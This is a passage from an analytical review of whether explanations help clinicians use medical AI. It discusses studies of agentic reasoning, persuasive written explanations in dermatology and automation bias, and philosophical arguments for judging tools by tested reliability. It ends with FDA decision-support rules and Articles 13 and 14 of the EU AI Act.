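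Yan and colleagues describe a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma whose heart is beating 194 times a minute. The usual first drug is adenosine, and a system without tools recommended it. The agentic system also chose adenosine at first, but then searched for the drug's safety in asthma, found evidence that it can dangerously narrow the airways, and changed its recommendation to verapamil, the correct answer. A physician who reads these steps can confirm that the patient has asthma and look up the guideline. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the physician still cannot see why the network started that search.

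Three physicians from separate American health systems judged outputs for 315 cases from sources such as medical examinations, textbooks and a journal's image quiz. The researchers ran OpenAI's o3 model in June 2025, once with its tools and once without them. They also ran GPT-4o, which answered without visible reasoning. Another language model checked whether each output contained the right answer. The instructions allowed up to five answers per case, so an output could count as right even if four of its answers were wrong.

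The physicians compared the written reasoning of the two versions of o3 without knowing which was which. They preferred the agentic version's reasoning in 265 cases (84.1 per cent), most often because it cited literature or guidelines. They rejected it in the other 50, and their most common complaint was that it was circular. They then ranked the final answers of all three systems by how willing they would be to adopt them.

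Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted if the physician ranked it first and as not trusted if the physician ranked it second or third. The totals in the table are calculated from the counts and percentages they report.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | about 205 | about 245 |
| Wrong answers ranked first ("over-reliance") | 49 (23.9%) | 67 (27.4%) |
| Right answers | about 110 | about 70 |
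| Right answers not ranked first ("AI aversion") | 5 (4.6%) | 37 (52.9%) |

Only one answer per case could come first, which may explain why, on these figures, the physicians seem to have recognised right answers far better when the system showed its searches. If both versions of o3 were right, the physician had to rank one lower, and Yan and colleagues counted that as distrust of a right answer. The agentic version came first with a right answer in about 105 cases. All 37 of the right answers counted as distrusted could have been in those cases, ranked below another right answer.

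The over-reliance figures have a similar flaw. When all three systems were wrong, the physician still had to rank one first, so she appeared to trust a wrong answer even if she would have rejected all three on a ward.

The agentic version was also right more often, in about 35 per cent of cases compared with 22 per cent, so physicians who ignored the searches and judged the answers by their own knowledge would still have ranked it first more often. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed other physicians to rank the same answers without seeing any reasoning.

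Physicians' opinions of the reasoning and of the answer were related. In the 50 cases where physicians rejected the agentic reasoning, they ranked its answer first only once. Yan and colleagues suggest that trust in the reasoning leads physicians to adopt the answer, but the reverse could also be true, since a physician who knows that an answer is wrong will probably dislike the argument for it. Their "behavioural trust" is also a stated preference, because the physicians made no decisions about patients.

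### How a visible argument might persuade

Lack and colleagues think people should be actively discouraged from asking language models for their reasons. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. They argue that a sentence in a chain of reasoning such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" resembles human deliberation, so readers easily come to believe the system can reason.

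Believing that a model can think would not be enough to make clinicians defer to it, since people don't defer to everyone who can think. According to Lack and colleagues, people defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do, and computers' reputation for precision encourages this belief. A clinician may then let the output replace her own weighing of the evidence, when she should treat it as one more piece of evidence. They cite a study in paediatric care in which some participants responded to an explanation that contradicted known medical facts by saying that "the model must know something I don't".

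They also argue that faithful reasons would not solve the problem. A chain of reasoning could show exactly how a model reached a wrong answer, and the reader might accept the answer anyway, as some clinicians did when a heatmap showed that a pneumonia score came from the bones. They claim that explanations make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations, but the antidepressant experiment they cite did not establish this. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

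### Skin diagnoses by lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct test by comparing written explanations with other kinds. In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. A neural network's predictions were right for ten photographs and wrong for two.

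Some participants saw only the network's prediction and its confidence level. Others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process pictures. GPT-4V was separate from the network, so its explanation could not be a record of how the network calculated the prediction.

The table shows how participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's output.

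| Shown with the prediction | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the network was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. They had the best overall result because the network was right for 10 of the 12 photographs. If these effects stayed the same size, written explanations would do better than the bare prediction when the network was right more than about 58 per cent of the time, and worse when it was right less often.

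The explanations for wrong predictions tended to apply real criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to see. They rarely mentioned signs that were absent. In one case, the network labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. A lay person could see the uneven shape in the photograph and take it as confirmation of melanoma.

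The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. They typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 images, which covered a much wider range of skin diseases. The AI's predictions were right for about 79 per cent of the images. On their own, the physicians put the right disease first 11.5 per cent of the time, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with the AI's suggestions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, Xu's department, reports that physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation.

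The physicians may have been less resistant to wrong advice than they appear. Their task was so hard that they started with few correct answers, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much, whereas the lay people started at 69.7 per cent. The lay people also chose between two options, so anyone who followed a wrong prediction was bound to be wrong.

According to Columbia DBMI, 320 medical students who did the same task as the experienced physicians deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

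Physicians were more likely to be misled by the AI if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis, and they deferred especially strongly when written explanations came first. The order mattered little in Pesapane's experiment with mammograms, perhaps because a rating that is off by one category is harder to notice than a wrong disease.

Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best when they saw only the prediction, and that written explanations improved their accuracy the least. Xu's experiment therefore gives no sign that reasons helped physicians tell right predictions from wrong ones, since that help should have made those who read the reasons more accurate than those who did not. The reasons did make lay people more willing to accept right and wrong predictions alike, and they seem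 to have had a similar effect on physicians who read them before forming their own view. Yan's physicians liked visible reasoning, but their rankings cannot show that it improved their judgement.

GPT-4V's explanations contained nothing that a physician could look up, whereas in the asthma case a physician could look up the guideline. Explanations that cite sources might expose more errors, if physicians read the sources.

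### Whether anyone checks the sources

Lack and colleagues cite an analysis in which fewer than 1 per cent of people who saw Google's AI summary of a topic clicked on a link to verify it. A physician has more reason to check than a member of the public, because a patient could come to harm, but she may have other patients waiting. Yan and colleagues found that physicians preferred the agentic system's reasoning mainly because of its citations, but they do not report whether the physicians opened the cited guidelines.

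In 15 of the 50 cases where physicians rejected the agentic reasoning, the system had found relevant literature but misapplied it. Confirming that a guideline exists would not reveal such an error. A physician would have to know the guideline already, or read the relevant passage and compare it with her patient. Reading and comparing take time, and she may have turned to the system to avoid a literature search.

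Newer products may also give physicians less to check. Yan and colleagues used o3 rather than GPT-5 because newer models hid their individual searches and intermediate steps from the user. Companies have since replaced all the models in these studies with more capable ones. If the replacements make fewer errors, checking them would also seem less worthwhile, as with a mammography program that is nearly always right.

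Some evidence from real consultations suggests that physicians do not simply copy a language model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that supports patients moving from primary care to a specialist. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, did little better than chance at identifying from physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot (p = 0.81). The notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment between consultations with and without the chatbot.

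The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the physicians did not adopt the chatbot's text directly. But the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, or if its assessments had matched what they would have written anyway. To learn whether physicians could resist a wrong assessment, researchers would have to identify the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong and compare its assessments with what the physicians did.

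## Whether testing can justify following an opaque tool

Researchers can find out how often any opaque tool is wrong by testing it on cases with known answers. This includes language models, whose stated reasons do not show their error rate. If a tool does well enough in such tests, a clinician may be justified in following it without an explanation.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism and credits the philosopher Alex John London with first stating it for medical AI. London argued in 2019 that hospitals should judge machine-learning models by the same evidence as other treatments, preferably randomised trials. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors use both drugs because experience and trials show that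 they work.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue from women with breast cancer, on the theory that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

London also warns that any preference for less accurate tools harms patients. Suppose an opaque program misses 5 cancers in 100 and a readable one misses 8. A hospital that chooses the readable program will miss three more cancers in every 100, so it needs to show that the choice benefits patients in some other way.

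Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma reached a similar position in 2021, starting from the philosophy of computer simulation. On Grote's account, they name four grounds for believing a model's output: validation, tests of whether the model still works when conditions change, its record in earlier use, and expert knowledge. London looks mainly at results for patients, while Durán and Jongsma also look at how people built and checked the model. Grote objects that their conditions are too vague because they do not specify how accurate or robust a model has to be.

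The developers of Sepsis Watch relied on the same idea when they compared their model to a laboratory test. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think such comparisons prove less than they seem to. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because users of complex equipment need to know how it can fail. That is a good reason to tell clinicians about a model's weaknesses, but testing can also reveal many of them.

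### Shen's argument from access to a model

Shen tries to prove that nobody needs to see inside a model to decide whether to trust it. He starts with the fact that a trained model is a mathematical function, so it always gives the same output for the same input if any random settings are also fixed. Unlike a colleague, who might become careless or dishonest, a model has no intentions, so he concludes that trusting it can only mean expecting it to behave in a certain way.

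The user then has to specify what she trusts the model to do. Shen calls this specification a contract, and it covers the task, the kind of data the model will receive and the result that counts as success. For the junior doctor with the chest X-ray, the contract might be that the program detects at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs among emergency patients at her hospital. How far the program deserves her trust is a probability:

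trustworthiness = P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

The vertical bar means "given". A "behaviour certificate" is a piece of evidence together with the conclusion it supports. For example, if the program found 96 of the 100 collapsed lungs in last year's X-rays, it will probably find most of next year's.

Shen then distinguishes four levels of access to a model:

- **Level 0:** the person does not know that the model exists.
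- **Level 1:** she knows about it and can see examples of its inputs and outputs, but has limited ability to run it.
- **Level 2:** she can run it at will on any data, but cannot see inside.
- **Level 3:** she can run it at will and see how it works.

According to the proof, anyone who can run a model on the tasks and data a contract covers can judge whether the model will fulfil that contract. Level 2 access allows this, so it is sufficient. Level 3 adds a view of the model's inside, which is therefore unnecessary.

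Shen adds that seeing inside a complex model is not enough by itself. A programmer can check a very short program by reading it, but she has to run a long one to find out what it does. Regulators likewise do not approve a drug just because the theory behind it sounds right.

The conclusion follows easily because Shen defines trust as an expectation about behaviour. A person who can observe all the behaviour that matters to her needs nothing else. Shen acknowledges that level 2 is sufficient only in principle, and that collecting the evidence can take enormous effort.

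Seeing how a model works can reduce the effort of testing it, especially when it has a fault. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, retell the case of a model that distinguished pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies by the snow in the background. It classified all its pictures correctly, and the fault became obvious only when researchers examined what it was responding to. A tester who could only run the model would have needed to think of trying a picture of a wolf on grass. Shen agrees that interpretability is particularly useful for finding such limits, though he thinks it is much weaker evidence that a model will work well.

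### What a ward doctor can test

The junior doctor is at level 1. She sees the program's estimate of 3 per cent for a patient whose true condition she does not know. She cannot test the program on 500 old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and with eleven patients waiting, she would not have time even if she could.

Her hospital's data team might be able to do this if the supplier allows it and the hospital has reliable diagnoses to compare with. The team would first have to choose a definition of sepsis if that were the condition being tested. A new version of the program would also need new tests.

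Shen wants developers to select the evidence and present it clearly, as lawyers do for a jury, so that users don't have to do all this work themselves. But then the doctor has to trust the developers as well as the model. Shen treats trust between people as a separate and harder problem, since a company's interests may differ from those of its users.

Independent researchers found Epic's first sepsis model much less accurate than the company had reported. A physician who relied on the company's figures would have had the kind of evidence Shen recommends, and it would have misled her. Shen's argument therefore justifies following a tool only to the extent that the physician has good reason to trust the test results and to think they apply to her patients.

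A clinician may be able to check part of this herself. Blackman and Veerapen point out that she can compare her patient's age or ethnicity with those of the people whose data trained the model, much as she would with a drug trial. She can do this without understanding the model's calculation, but only if the developers publish details of the training population.

### New hospitals and disagreements

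Grote accepts that models need clinical trials, but he thinks opacity makes it harder to ensure that a model works outside the setting where its developers trained it, and to combine its output with a clinician's judgement.

A drug that works in a trial will usually work in another hospital in the same city, but a model may not, because the other hospital may use different cameras, label its data differently or treat different patients. Grote cites a study of models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders. They could do much worse at a hospital that labels images and positions patients differently.

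Opacity makes such faults harder to find in advance, but Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere. Blackman and Veerapen argue that a hospital can identify the risk from how developers collected their data and tested the model, and that a model can give a sensible explanation and still be wrong. A test at the new hospital would show more directly whether the model works there. It need not endanger patients, because the hospital can run the model silently first, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch.

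Cinà and colleagues want every model tested thoroughly, and treat the need for explanation as a separate question that depends on the task. A program that speeds up the reconstruction of scans may need no explanation, while a program that predicts complications may need one if clinicians have to assess the basis for its predictions. Developers could also use explanations to discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

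Disagreements with a tool are harder for a doctor to settle if she does not know what it took into account. One author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen says that a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with an opaque model's may be in a "rationally irresolvable situation". Cinà and colleagues say an explanation might show that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when the clinician finds it worrying, which would give her a reason to set the prediction aside. They think this works better for health records than for images, because a highlighted patch of pixels lacks the clear meaning of a blood glucose reading.

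### Whether clinicians use interpretable tools better

Blackman and Veerapen quote a different reply to London, from critics who say the case for accuracy wrongly assumes that a more accurate tool must lead to better health for patients. Clinicians may ignore an accurate tool or follow it at the wrong moments. The critics hold that a less accurate but interpretable tool could therefore help patients more, if clinicians were more willing to use it and better at judging when to follow it.

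This is possible, but it doesn't fully answer London. He wants trials that measure patients' health, which would also capture the effects of clinicians' reactions to the tool. If clinicians ignored the opaque tool, their patients would do no better, and the trial would show it.

The critics' argument also assumes that clinicians use interpretable tools better than opaque ones, but there is little evidence for this. Introducing the CT Head Rule did not reduce scanning, clinicians preferred TREWS to a simpler rule, and lay people who could see how a model priced apartments were worse at correcting its largest errors. None of these comparisons is conclusive, because the tools also differed in accuracy or timing, or the participants were not clinicians.

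A direct test would give some clinicians an accurate opaque tool and others a less accurate interpretable one, then compare how their patients fared. Grote favours interpretable models but acknowledges that researchers have yet to show their clinical benefit. His main example is a mammography model that compares parts of a new image with stored examples, much like the fetal ultrasound model. Radiologists achieved an AUROC of 0.91 on its task, about seven points higher than the model. It was unknown whether the comparisons would help radiologists make fewer errors. In the fetal study, such comparisons brought no clear gain in accuracy.

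Hospitals may not have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Grote discusses, denies that complex models are always more accurate. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that performed as well as the most accurate machine-learning methods and is as easy to read as a conventional score.

Blackman and Veerapen respond that interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best interpretable model can match but not beat the best model overall. This is true of the best models anyone could build, but a hospital has to choose among the models that exist, and the most accurate of those may be an interpretable one.

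### An example with 100 patients

Suppose an opaque tool answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients. Eighty resemble the people the developers tested it on, and it is right for 92 per cent of them. The other 20 are over 85, an age group the developers left out of their tests, and it is right for only half of them. The doctor, working alone, is right for 80 per cent of each group.

| What the doctor does | Correct among the 80 | Correct among the 20 | Total correct |
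|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the tool | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Always follows the tool | 73.6 | 10 | 83.6 |
| Follows it only for patients under 85 or aged 85 | 73.6 | 16 | 89.6 |

The decimals are averages over many groups of 100 patients. Always following the tool is better than never following it, but the doctor makes six more correct decisions if she knows that the tool is unreliable for patients over 85. Testers could tell her this after measuring the tool's accuracy in each age group, so she does not need to know how it works.

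She can use the same figures when she and the tool disagree. If their errors are independent, the tool will be right in about 74 per cent of disagreements over younger patients (0.184 out of 0.248), and she will be right in 80 per cent of those over the oldest patients. She can therefore resolve the conflict, although she still cannot be certain about any one patient.

The critics' reply to London also works in this example, under certain conditions. Suppose a readable tool is right for 88 per cent of the younger group and 50 per cent of the older one, or 80.4 per cent overall, which makes it less accurate than the opaque tool. If its calculation let the doctor see that it was unsuitable for very old patients, and she followed it only for the others, 86.4 per cent of her decisions would be correct. That is more than if she always followed the opaque tool (83.6 per cent), but less than if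 she followed the opaque tool only where tests had shown it to be reliable (89.6 per cent).

Without tests by age, a doctor would have to guess which patients the tool is unsuitable for. Overriding it would gain her 0.3 correct decisions on average for each older patient and lose her 0.12 for each younger one. If she overrode it for 10 of the 20 older patients and 25 of the younger ones, her gains and losses would cancel out.

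Testing by subgroup has limits too. Someone has to think of the right subgroup, and age is a more obvious choice than the position of a patient's shoulders. The subgroup also has to be large enough. If a hospital tested the tool on ten patients over 85 and it was right for five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 19 to 81 per cent, so the tool might still be as good as the doctor.

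The doctor's accuracy on the older patients may also fall below 80 per cent once she has seen the tool's answer. Hiding the answer might not fully restore her accuracy, judging by the experiment in which researchers withheld a model's wrong scores.

Even a doctor who knows exactly how accurate the tool is in each age group would still make 10.4 wrong decisions among the 100 patients. If the doctor's and the tool's errors are independent, at least one of them is right for 96.7 patients, so someone who always knew which to believe could avoid most of those errors. Subgroup figures do not show which of the younger patients the tool got wrong. An explanation of each output might help identify them, but in the Michigan experiment heatmaps did little to help clinicians recognise a biased score.

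### The American test of independent review

In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the excluded software "non-device" software and the rest "device" software. The FDA regulates device software as medical devices, while developers can sell non-device software without going through that regulatory process.

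Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exemption. The one about explanation, quoted in Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), requires that the software be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient. Another criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, so a mammography program cannot qualify however well it explains its output.

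Yoon and colleagues found it unclear whether independent review requires a full understanding of how a model works. The FDA's recommendations, as the law firm Frier Levitt summarises them, do not seem to require this. The software or its label should state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm. According to National Law Review, the software should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown. Much of this is closer to Shen's behaviour certificates than to showing how the model calculates its output.

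The FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 6 January (Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). The new guidance is more permissive than the 2022 guidance in at least one respect, because it more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation rather than a list of options (Hardian Health, *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*).

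The FDA also removed most of the language that automatically denied the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, according to National Law Review, although one such passage remained, perhaps by oversight. The FDA now considers urgency and the degree of automation when it decides whether a clinician can really review the basis of a recommendation. Urgency seems relevant, since pathologists relied on a program more when they were under time pressure.

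The exemption assumes that a clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation will not depend on the recommendation itself. But the test is whether the software is intended to make that review possible. A clinician may have the information and not use it, as many participants did in the apartment experiments, or use it and still accept a wrong answer.

The law also lets the clinician's review replace the regulator's, although the two can reveal different things. The nurse can check that her score card adds up to five, but she needs results from other patients to tell whether five is the right point at which to call a doctor. Grote notes that machine-learning models classed as devices go through the same evaluation as other devices, so an opaque tool that fails the legal test may get closer outside scrutiny than a readable one that passes.

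Yoon and colleagues think the exemption may also shift responsibility from developers to clinicians. If a physician could see that a model's reasoning was faulty and followed it anyway, she seems more to blame than one who had no way of knowing.

A 2018 lawsuit concerned a doctor who prescribed two weight-loss drugs that a decision-support program had recommended, although the combination was unsafe for the patient, who died. A court first ruled for the doctor and the software company because it considered the medical expert who criticised the doctor insufficiently qualified in computer programming. An appeals court overturned that ruling. The expert had argued that the doctor should have exercised independent judgement before following the program's recommendation, and that argument does not depend on how the program worked.

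### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

European law does not give developers the same choice between explanation and oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an outside body. The maker of a high-risk system must meet requirements for both testing and transparency.

Article 13 requires that users of a high-risk system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could endanger health. They must also describe any features that help explain its output. The article does not explicitly require that users be able to follow the calculation, so a maker could probably comply with an opaque model if its behaviour and limits were clear enough.

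Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

These articles do not yet bind the makers of medical devices, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

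Article 14 is based on the assumption that clinicians who know about a system's limits and about automation bias will be better able to resist its mistakes. General awareness may not be enough, since planted errors in Qazi's trial lowered the scores of physicians who had been trained in AI.

Specific warnings may help more, and Article 13 provides for some. Where appropriate, the instructions must report how well the system performs for particular groups of people the maker intends it to be used on. For the invented tool, that could mean a separate accuracy figure for patients over 85. If the maker instead declared the tool unsuitable for anyone over 85, the doctor would know not to follow it for those patients, though she would not learn that it was right for only half of them.
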